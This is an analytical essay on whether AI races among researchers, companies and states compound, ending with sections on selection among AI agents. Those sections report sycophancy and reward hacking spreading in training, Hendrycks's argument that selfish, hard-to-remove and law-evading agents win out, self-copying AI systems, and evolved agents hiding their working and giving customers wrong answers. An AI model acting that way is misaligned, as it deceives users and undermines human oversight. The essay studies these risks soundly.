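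Division at home can sometimes help a country reach international agreements, because a divided public may approve treaties that a united one would reject. In Putnam's example, 45% of people would accept only treaty A, another 45% would accept only treaty B, and 10% would accept either. Each treaty could then win 55% of the vote against no treaty. If instead 90% would accept only A and 10% would accept either, only A could pass.

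This does not work if people at home want much the same thing and disagree only about how hard to bargain. Hawks then make a treaty harder to pass, and nobody at home welcomes the other side's demands. Putnam gives the Cold War nuclear arms talks as an example. A treaty on safety testing might have more domestic support than an ordinary arms treaty, because engineers or careful firms might welcome foreign pressure for limits they already wanted.

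In Putnam's account, foreign pressure had this effect before the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to extra government spending and tax cuts worth 1% of its national income, Japan promised to aim for faster growth, and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels. A minority in each government already favoured the policy foreigners were demanding but could not get it adopted. Officials in the German chancellor's office wanted the stimulus, but the finance ministry and the central bank opposed it. American negotiators sometimes invited other governments to press the United States harder about its oil imports.

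The international deal gave these minorities something to offer. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage, in which a negotiator uses an agreement abroad to create a choice that people at home did not have before. Voters who oppose higher oil prices, for example, may accept them in return for export jobs that depend on growth in other countries. In the pact-and-treaty model, each agreement likewise makes the other worthwhile, so both can fail together, but reaching either one can also make the other succeed.

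Germany and Japan carried out their parts of the Bonn agreement more than six months before President Jimmy Carter acted on oil prices, and nothing in the agreement protected them if he did not. During the talks, they had worried more that Congress would stop him than that he would cheat. Carter emphasised that each leader had been careful "not to promise more than he can deliver". He kept his promise, although his closest political advisers opposed it.

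The summit is a clear counterexample to the idea that negotiating on two levels must make agreement harder. But one success cannot show how often such deals work, and Putnam admits that nobody can be sure what the governments would have done without the summit. Economists also later disputed whether the policies were wise.

A deal may need approval at more than two levels. When the United States negotiated with the European Community over farm trade, every member government had to agree, and each needed support in its own country, perhaps from several coalition parties. American farm organisations had to win over their own regions and industries. Each extra approval can add a veto, but also another group with something to trade.

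Some failures don't come from having several levels. According to Putnam, about 80% of the American public and Senate favoured the Versailles Treaty of 1919 with some reservations, and Britain and France would have accepted those reservations. President Woodrow Wilson refused them, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

### Acting before there is a treaty

In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued that cities, states, firms and families could and should reduce greenhouse gas emissions before the world had an enforceable climate treaty. In a polycentric system, many centres of decision-making act with some independence but take one another into account.

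Ostrom's argument rested on decades of research into forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. The usual theory predicted that people who share such a resource would ruin it unless an outside authority stopped them, but many small and medium-sized groups had made and enforced their own rules. She identified eight principles that the lasting arrangements tended to follow. Two concern the levels above the users. As *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists them, governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules, and users of a resource within a larger system organise their rules and monitoring in nested layers. A government that forbids its firms to agree on a testing period would violate the first of these two.

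Later research broadly supports the principles. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) analysed 91 studies and found the principles well supported. *What makes communities successful in managing their shared resources* (ASU News, 2016) reports on more than 60 further cases, in which successful groups followed most of the principles but not necessarily all, and certain combinations made success more likely. The evidence comes mostly from people who share a local resource, and few of them faced a rival that could take over their whole market while they held back.

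For climate change, Ostrom's case depends on benefits that people receive without a treaty. Better insulation lowers a family's heating bills, and less traffic gives a city cleaner air. In the pact-and-treaty model, such benefits raise h. If they raise it above d, people can act without knowing what anyone else will do. Smaller benefits still reduce how confident people need to be that others will act. Ostrom also hoped that people would learn from local experiments and come to trust that others were doing their share.

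Her examples of early action included a pledge by the mayors of 1,026 American cities to cut emissions to at least 5% below their 1990 level, and a 32% reduction in electricity use in student residences at Oberlin College through feedback, education and incentives. But the pledge does not show that emissions fell, and a student residence that saves electricity does not lose business to one that uses more.

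Ostrom acknowledged that acting at many levels also creates problems. Limits in one place can drive factories or logging to another, which is the cost d in the model. Rules that differ between regions can discourage investment in cleaner technology. Firms can also exploit the rules. One international scheme gave refrigerant manufacturers credits for destroying a waste gas created in production. They could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerants, and some seemed to be making the gas mainly for the credits. Many governments and firms were also increasing their emissions while others cut theirs.

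Ostrom's related article, *Nested externalities and polycentric institutions* (2010), calls a global regime a necessity and describes smaller efforts as a way to start reducing emissions and put pressure on governments. Global emissions were still higher in the early 2020s than when she wrote. In a race over safety, her argument is most convincing for precautions that at least partly pay for themselves, such as tests that catch faults before customers do, and less convincing for those that protect only people abroad or in the future.

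### Experiments with local and global funds

Nested public goods experiments test whether people will cooperate with a large group when they could cooperate with a smaller one instead. Each participant divides money between a private account, a fund for a local group and a fund for a larger group that contains it. The participants are individuals rather than firms or states, and the groups are usually not fighting each other, so the experiments show how people divide their cooperation between levels but not whether a race at one level blocks an agreement at another.

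Buchan, Grimalda and colleagues (2009), in *Globalization and human cooperation*, ran an experiment in the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. Each person had ten tokens. The experimenters doubled the tokens placed in a local fund and divided them among four people from the same area. They tripled those placed in a world fund and divided them among twelve people, eight of whom lived in other countries. A token in the local fund therefore returned half a token to its giver, and one in the world fund returned a quarter, although the world fund produced more in total. People in more globalised countries, and people with more international connections, gave more to the world fund relative to the local one. The researchers could not assign people to more or less globalised lives, so something else about them might explain the difference.

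Loyalty to a larger group does not seem to require less loyalty to a smaller one. Using data from the same six countries, *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2023) found that people who identified with humanity as a whole cooperated no less with local and national groups. Such people may be uncommon, though. *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation* (2018), by the same researchers, found that participants felt much less attached to the world than to their country or local area.

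A local fund can still draw cooperation away from a global one. Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani (2025), in *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, assigned people to 171 groups of six, each split into two local groups of three. In each of 20 rounds, every player had one coin to keep or invest. If at least four of the six invested in the global fund, all six received 2 coins. In some groups, players could instead invest in a local fund, which paid 2 coins to each of its three members if at least two of them invested. As in the pact-and-treaty model, investing made sense only if enough others did, and nobody investing was also an equilibrium.

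When only the global fund was available, players invested in it 68.1% of the time, and groups reached its threshold in 71.4% of rounds. When players also had a local fund, these figures fell to 44.7% and 43.2%. Players kept their coins about as often in both versions, so they had not become more selfish. They split their investments between the two funds and missed the global target more often. The local fund raised the maximum average earnings over the game from about 47 coins to 60, but actual earnings fell slightly, from 34.6 coins to 32.4. Raising the global reward from 2 coins to 2.5 brought global investment back up to 60.7%.

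The local fund weakened global cooperation without hostility between the groups. Something similar could happen if people put so much effort into a local safety agreement that they had too little left for a treaty. In the pact-and-treaty model, by contrast, each agreement supports the other. So whether action at one level helps or hinders another depends partly on whether both draw on the same limited money, time or political support.

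Punishment can affect which group people cooperate with. In *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game* (Kitakaji and Inaba, 2026), 120 people played 20 rounds in groups of six, each divided into two subgroups of three. Each point put in a local fund produced 2 points for the three members of that subgroup, while each point put in the global fund produced 3 points for all six. Half the participants could also pay to reduce others' earnings by three times what they spent.

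| Share of points | No punishment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 52.6% | 25.2% |
| Given to the local fund | 26.4% | 31.0% |
| Given to the global fund | 21.0% | 43.8% |

Punishment doubled the share that went to the global fund but did not significantly change net earnings once the researchers counted its costs. Some groups settled on global cooperation and others on local cooperation. Kitakaji and Inaba also describe an earlier experiment by Otten and colleagues, in which punishment increased cooperation only among people who had already played a simpler game with a single fund. Otten and colleagues thought that players disagreed about which fund deserved support, so those who were punished could not tell what to do differently. Enforcement may therefore work poorly until people agree on the level at which to cooperate.

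Cooperation at a smaller scale can support cooperation at a larger one if people connect the two. Hauser and colleagues (2016) had groups of about 39 people contribute to a shared fund. After each round, everyone played a prisoner's dilemma with their two nearest neighbours. People cooperated with neighbours who had contributed to the fund and withheld cooperation from those who had not, which kept contributions going in a group normally too large for reciprocity to work well. Neighbours had to be able to see each other's contributions for this to work. Firms and governments could use the same method only if they could find out who was keeping the larger agreement and had other dealings with each other in which to respond.

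## How do the races among AI researchers, companies and states affect one another?

In 2026 AI researchers, companies and governments discussed slowing down, and most said someone else stood in the way. Employees cited the pressure on their companies and countries, chief executives cited their competitors and the law, and President Donald Trump cited China. If they were right, rivalry at each level made restraint harder at another, as the compounding argument requires. But in the same months companies copied some of one another's precautions, and governments that refused to slow down agreed to weaker measures.

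### What employees asked for

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone's capacity to control them. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow this process alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the process, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

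This testimony supports the third premise of the compounding argument, that rivals who hold back at one level lose ground at another. The signers see the pressure from inside, but they also have a motive to believe the premise, because it places the cause of the hurry outside their own companies. They included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so some of the people who set the pace were saying that they could not change it alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

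There is hardly any evidence about competition for promotion, like that between the engineers in the opening example. No public figures show whether AI companies favour people who ship early over people who ask for more tests, although resignations are easier to observe.

### Do departures select for less cautious staff?

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development* quotes his warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in public express the same fear in private. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) reports that Robinson called the company's culture "broken" and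 that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to leave too, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

If cautious people leave more often than others, a company becomes less cautious without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are cautious, and 20% of them leave in a year, along with 5% of the rest. The cautious share falls from 30% to 26.5%. To restore it, the company would have to fill 60 of the 95 vacancies with cautious people, who may be the least willing to apply. Bengio's advice could also favor less careful companies. If the staff of the most careful company took it most seriously, that company would lose the most people, and less careful rivals would gain on it.

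The resignations fit this pattern, but a few well-known cases cannot show how common it is. An OpenAI employee's remark that worried colleagues often left by choice also fits, but it is only one person's impression. Even if worried researchers are more likely to leave, that does not show that leaving does harm. A company that fears losing scarce researchers may become more careful in order to keep them, and if enough people left at once, the work would slow.

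People who leave an AI company can also affect the other levels of competition. Within days of resigning, Coxon called on national television for international rules and for the United States and China to slow down together (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). By then, members of Congress from both parties were demanding action. Other warnings came out the same week, so it is unclear how much effect Coxon's departure had on its own. However, an anonymous objection inside Anthropic would hardly have reached as many people.

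Researchers who stay at AI companies can do work that outsiders cannot. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, stayed despite putting the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%. When Anthropic decided in the autumn to strengthen its precautions, it moved dozens of engineers to safety, security and compliance teams and began to transfer more than 100 others (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). A company that had lost most of its safety-minded staff would have found this harder. The choice between staying and leaving therefore depends on whether managers listen, who else would fill the post, and what the researcher would do outside.

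### An experiment on falling behind

It is hard to observe whether competition makes AI companies less careful, because they do not publish lists of the tests they skipped. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied the question with 338 people in an online game. Each person played a company racing against one other. In every round both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, whatever the other player did:

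| Player's points in a round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the players did not know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But a player who won or tied after choosing Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

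Players have a strong incentive to take a small risk under these rules. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and averages 99 points even in the riskiest version, because one Unsafe round in nine brings only a 10% chance of a setback.

Both preregistered predictions failed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and more risk-tolerant people were not significantly more likely to choose it. The clearest pattern in a later search of 2,888 decisions was that people tended to copy an unsafe rival. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

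The result in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they trailed by. This association was narrowly statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another that left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). It also did not hold among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, where those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

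Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations do not establish causes. Every version of the game had the same amount of competition, so the experiment cannot show whether more competition leads to more risk. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI accident could hurt people who had no part in the race. The game also had only one level of competition. To test compounding, researchers would need to have teams compete, and compare teams whose members also compete with one another to teams whose members do not.

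Experts regard the race as dangerous. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 of them to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity. The experts estimated that, if practices stayed the same, there was a 16.6% chance that competition would lead within five years to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical countermeasures, their estimate fell to 10% or less, while five other risks stayed above that level, so they seem to have considered the race easier to restrain than some other dangers. But the survey grouped competition among companies with competition among states, so the results don't show how much of the danger the experts attributed to each.

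### Precautions that companies copied

Amodei argues that companies also push one another towards caution, which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many of Anthropic's recruits join because of some responsible practice at the company. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says "almost without fail" then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, the levels of competition partly oppose each other, because competition for staff rewards care and so counters the pressure for speed from competition for customers. However, his evidence is his own experience at Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic.

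A clearer case came in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He said Anthropic would do so whether or not its rivals did. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, called this a great idea and promised the same shortly afterwards. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company would monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems.

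The practice became weaker as it spread. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord did not name a common auditor or set a standard testing method. Mowshowitz argues that the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI did not receive everything the companies had promised, partly because the companies wanted to protect trade secrets. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (October 2026) announced that it had let in six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

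Still, competitors matched a precaution within weeks, without a treaty or a law requiring it. Evaluators take up staff time and may see secrets, but a company can admit them and keep training its next model at full speed. Companies were less ready to match one another's longer training schedules, which are a greater sacrifice.

### Six weeks' delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The company wanted at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human intentions. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

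The six-week delay is substantial compared with the leads that Amodei gives. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he thinks that one American developer seldom leads another by more than a few months, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, and 12% to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese one. The story also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. By that estimate, six weeks of work in late 2026 brought roughly as much progress as twelve weeks had in 2025.

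The gain to everyone else appears much smaller. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's competitors could carry on, and Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's own smaller-scale research would continue. If Anthropic fell back by the full six weeks, it would lose 14 to 21 days for each day the world gained, though the true ratio must be lower because its continuing research would make up some of the lost time. This gap explains why a company might want its rivals to be bound as well. If they all waited six weeks, none would lose ground to another, and the world would gain far more than three days.

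The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, the largest on record. This is poor evidence that investors liked the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day. Anthropic's prospectus had also disclosed in October that the company was delaying a training run by more than a month, and had warned that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. The newsletter's more serious objection is that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, so outsiders cannot confirm that it changed. Rivals therefore have little reason to match the delay.

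An earlier decision may have set Anthropic back more. According to the same newsletter, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of its lead of several months. Anthropic was still among the leading companies at the end of the year. A company in that position has some room to delay a release, but one that is already behind may have none. The race experiment tried to study that second situation, but its results were not very conclusive.

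### Why companies turned to governments

Anthropic could delay its own model, but Amodei's September plan also depended on other companies and on governments. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance. Amodei added that the steps did not have to follow this order strictly.

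Competition law is an obstacle to the second step. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The law generally bars rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a pact to train less powerful models could look like such an agreement. This obstacle doesn't come from a race between states. Legislators wrote these laws to protect customers from cartels, and they could make an exception for safety without negotiating with China.

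Rivalry between states also limits the plan. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but also because he values AI's benefits and believes that companies can build it safely. He presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead. But he wrote that an extra "year or two" before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the danger, and a lead of six to twelve months is too short to provide that. The companies would need China to slow down as well, or the United States would have to widen its lead, for example by restricting chip exports, which Amodei supports. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is effectively larger, because he doubts that Chinese companies would push the frontier much further if American ones slowed down. If he is right, a domestic agreement could achieve more before a treaty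 became necessary.

Trump rejected the proposal the next day. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he said "Whoever wins AI, wins," and that he described the warnings as a hoax. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted some safety measures but feared losing the country's edge over China. This is the best evidence from 2026 that a race between states blocked an agreement among firms. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had publicly agreed on the need for a slower pace, but the government whose help they needed refused, citing competition with China. Trump also opposed regulation because he saw AI as a source of economic growth and questioned the motives of the executives who asked for rules, so he might well have refused even without that competition.

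David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, disputed the need for government help. He argued that companies that feared their own models could slow down without permission, and that they already had a selfish reason to do so, because they could owe large sums if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He also accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors. The liability argument has some force, but courts can make a company pay only what it has, and only after the harm. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei answers that a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public, so the rules must bind all companies at the frontier. He would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers the charge that he wants to hold back newcomers.

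Trump did not refuse every measure. In August the government had met the leading companies about a voluntary framework for reviewing new models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The September accord came about two weeks after Trump dismissed the warnings. At most, rivalry with China blocked binding limits on speed. It left room for audits that companies could accept without falling behind.

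### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A government can also influence a race among companies by choosing which of them to buy from. Anthropic had supplied AI for the American government's classified networks since June 2024. The company wanted written assurances that the Defense Department would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted unrestricted access, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026).

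The talks collapsed in late February. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hours later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply-chain risk", a label the government had never before applied to an American company, and declared that no military contractor could do any business with it. Anthropic replied that no punishment would change its position and that Hegseth had no legal power to impose such a wide ban. According to the company's legal complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, the department had earlier accepted the same two limits.

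The government announced a deal with OpenAI at about the same time. The public record doesn't quite establish that the government replaced a supplier that insists on limits with one that does not, although it looks that way. Outsiders can't tell how far the two companies' limits differed without the deal's full terms, and Anthropic said in a March statement that even OpenAI had later called the deal confusing.

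Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had wanted "to make a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks, as Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as such a risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). For now the department can bar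 Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it.

The majority's reasoning is awkward for a company that wants to keep such limits. A company's ability to hold a model back makes its promise of restraint credible to the public, but the same ability made Anthropic look unreliable to its military customer. Still, the selection pressure was weak. Anthropic lost government work but raised $81 billion from investors nine months later. Incentive pressure may matter more. If Judge Lin was right about the motive, the government was trying to influence every other company that might set similar terms, and most of them could less easily afford to lose such a customer.

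The dispute is also only partial evidence of compounding. In these documents, the government based its case on national security and the terms of a contract, not on a race with China. It punished Anthropic in this dispute for restricting its models too much, but in June it banned two of the company's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their safeguards against cyberattacks. It had to use export-control law for the ban because Congress had passed no law on AI safety. Military competition works against a company's limits on weapons and surveillance, but it can support precautions against hackers, who also threaten the state.

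### China's reply and the Paris Call

If American companies agree to slow AI development while their government restricts China's access to chips, China may see them as competitors uniting against it. The state newspaper *China Daily* described Anthropic's call for a slowdown as a response to Chinese competition, intended partly "to blunt China's AI advance", according to passages quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. It compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. China's foreign ministry also warned that fearmongering and "vicious competition" could disrupt efforts to govern AI, as NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* reports.

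In the pact-and-treaty model, an agreement among firms makes an agreement between governments easier to reach. The Chinese reply suggests that it can also make one harder to reach if it comes with measures to keep a rival state behind. Amodei wants both the firms' agreement and such measures, because a larger lead would let American companies slow down for longer without China's help. But the export controls that provide this lead also give China grounds to doubt that the purpose is safety.

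In its reply, the state newspaper *China Daily* also wrote that the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, and Chinese regulators have acknowledged that AI might escape human control. But neither the newspaper nor the American executives had to give anything up to make their statements.

Other governments have tried to bring companies and states into one agreement. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). The companies signed despite their rivalry, but they accepted no deadlines and no common limits on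 risk, so a signer could keep its word without slowing down. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

The United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents around the time of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, and they planned talks on AI safety. The hotline helps both countries even if they keep racing, because neither wants to mistake the other's accident for an attack. They have not agreed to limit how fast they develop AI.

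## Do AI agents add a further level of selection?

AI agents already undergo selection, since training, developers and customers all favour some over others. It is less clear whether they form their own level of selection, as they do in Harré's equation, or are just a new means by which firms and states compete. One test is who gains from the traits that spread. If a trait spreads because it benefits the agent's owner, the agent is passing on the competitive pressure its owner faces, but if it spreads even though the owner loses by it, agents are adding a pressure of their own.

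### Selection in training and in the market

Selection begins during training, before anyone uses the agent. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the Price equation describes this process. The population is the set of answers the model might give, and an answer's fitness, w, is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The variable z records whether an answer shows some trait, such as agreeing with the user. Training doesn't change whether a given answer shows the trait, so the second term of the equation is zero and the trait's share changes by Cov(w, z). A trait that nobody rewards can therefore spread if it is more common among high-scoring answers.

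Soubki and Tan's team tested this on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions with four options and a user's hint. The model scored only for correct answers. When hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. Following such hints helps a model that is guessing. If hints are right half the time, it scores 50% by following them and 17% by choosing at random among the other three options. If they are right a quarter of the time, both methods score 25%. The covariance closely matched the measured change.

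By the test above, this is added pressure. A developer who rewards correct sums wants a model that can do arithmetic and gains nothing from one that agrees with mistaken users. The forum post *Physics of RL* gives a toy model of a more worrying case, in which an AI reasons about how to get a high score. Even if such reasoning is very rare at first, it can dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough.

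Developers then choose which trained versions to release and which to build on. Customers choose which to keep paying for. They also write instructions, so two agents that run on the same model can behave differently.

Competing firms can use copies of the same model, so agents are not neatly nested inside firms. Competition between firms acts only on differences between them. If every firm in an industry uses the same model, their agents are equally honest except where instructions differ, so competition between those firms cannot make the model itself more or less honest. The model's honesty depends on the few companies that develop models.

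*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes changes in how information is stored and passed on from events that also create a new, clearly defined unit of selection. Firms that adopt agents seem to be going through the first kind of change. A firm can replace all its agents with another developer's and still be the same firm, which an animal could not do with its cells.

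### Hendrycks's argument and the case for domestication

The best-known argument that selection will make AI agents dangerous predates most of the evidence. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that AI agents would meet the conditions for natural selection because they vary, resemble earlier versions and spread at different rates. He also argued that the most successful agents would probably be selfish, meaning that their behaviour would spread their own design at others' expense, whether or not they intended it to.

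For example, some firms might tell their agents never to break the law, while others might tell theirs only to avoid getting caught. The second group would have more options and generally do better, so other firms would copy them. A firm might also use two agents, one easy to switch off and the other so involved in daily work that removing it would be inconvenient. The firm is more likely to still be using the second agent a year later.

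Hendrycks also doubted that the usual sources of cooperation would protect people. Reciprocity would last only while people had something to offer. Kinship would make AI systems favour one another. Competition between groups would favour all-AI groups once human members slowed a group down. Hendrycks proposed better training objectives, checks inside AI systems, and institutions to restrain them, but thought none would be enough alone.

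The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* that this would be a grave danger if AI systems reproduced without human supervision. For now, people control the copying. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes current methods as domestication, because people set the benchmarks and decide which variants to keep. Dogs also evolved, but towards what their breeders wanted. His later essay *What Does AI Want?* adds that a moth with deceptive markings leaves more offspring if the markings work, whereas how well a deployed model deceives anyone has no effect on its future copies.

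That last claim seems too strong. Customers keep agents that impress them, and an agent can impress them by hiding its mistakes. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) similarly objects that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks. A developer who runs 1,000 tests has about a 10% chance of seeing it, but customers who set a million tasks will see it about a hundred times. Boudry answers that dog breeders also selected for outward traits without understanding what produced them. Unlike a dog, though, one model can work in thousands of firms at once, which gives a rare failure many more chances to occur.

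The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and Müller and colleagues accept that AI may have taken only the first steps towards uncontrolled evolution. They disagree about how near the danger is. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to be able to measure when a group of agents can evolve enough to need controls.

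This debate is mostly about agents that escape human control. Recent experiments suggest that harmful traits can also spread while people control all the copying.

### Agents that evolved to give wrong answers

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran markets of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. In each round, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, built from five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

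In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of one) they wrote. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents by picking prompts from among the five most profitable survivors and having Claude rewrite them with some variation. No agent knew the payment rule or how well it was doing, so none could adjust its behaviour to earn more, and selection operated without incentive pressure.

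In a neutral version without money, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other agents, also chosen at random. Each version ran ten times.

| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fines for wrong answers** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
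| **Charges for tokens** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **Neutral** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Wrong answers spread in the second market although nothing there rewarded them. They spread because the model does long sums better when it writes out its working, which uses more tokens. An agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. The surviving prompts told agents to show no steps, and one included the line "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from the same founder. An agent that wrote 160 tokens still lost 60 units a round, so the pressure to write less had not ended.

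Accuracy seemed to rise in the neutral version, perhaps because rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate, but the rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs. Some of the improvement under fines may therefore have come from the rewriting, although accuracy there ended significantly higher than in the neutral version. The increase in tokens under fines did not differ significantly from the change in the neutral version, so Pilgrim and colleagues do not attribute it to selection. The fall in accuracy under token charges is the clearest effect in the experiment because it ran opposite to the apparent rise in the neutral version.

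The owners of these agents would have saved money at the expense of customers who paid for wrong answers. If the customers had checked the sums and refused to pay for wrong answers, the second market would have become much like the first. Customers would find legal advice or a safety test much harder to check than a sum. The experiment used only one model and one kind of task, and the agents never interacted, so it shows that such a collapse can happen, but not how common it is.

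### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

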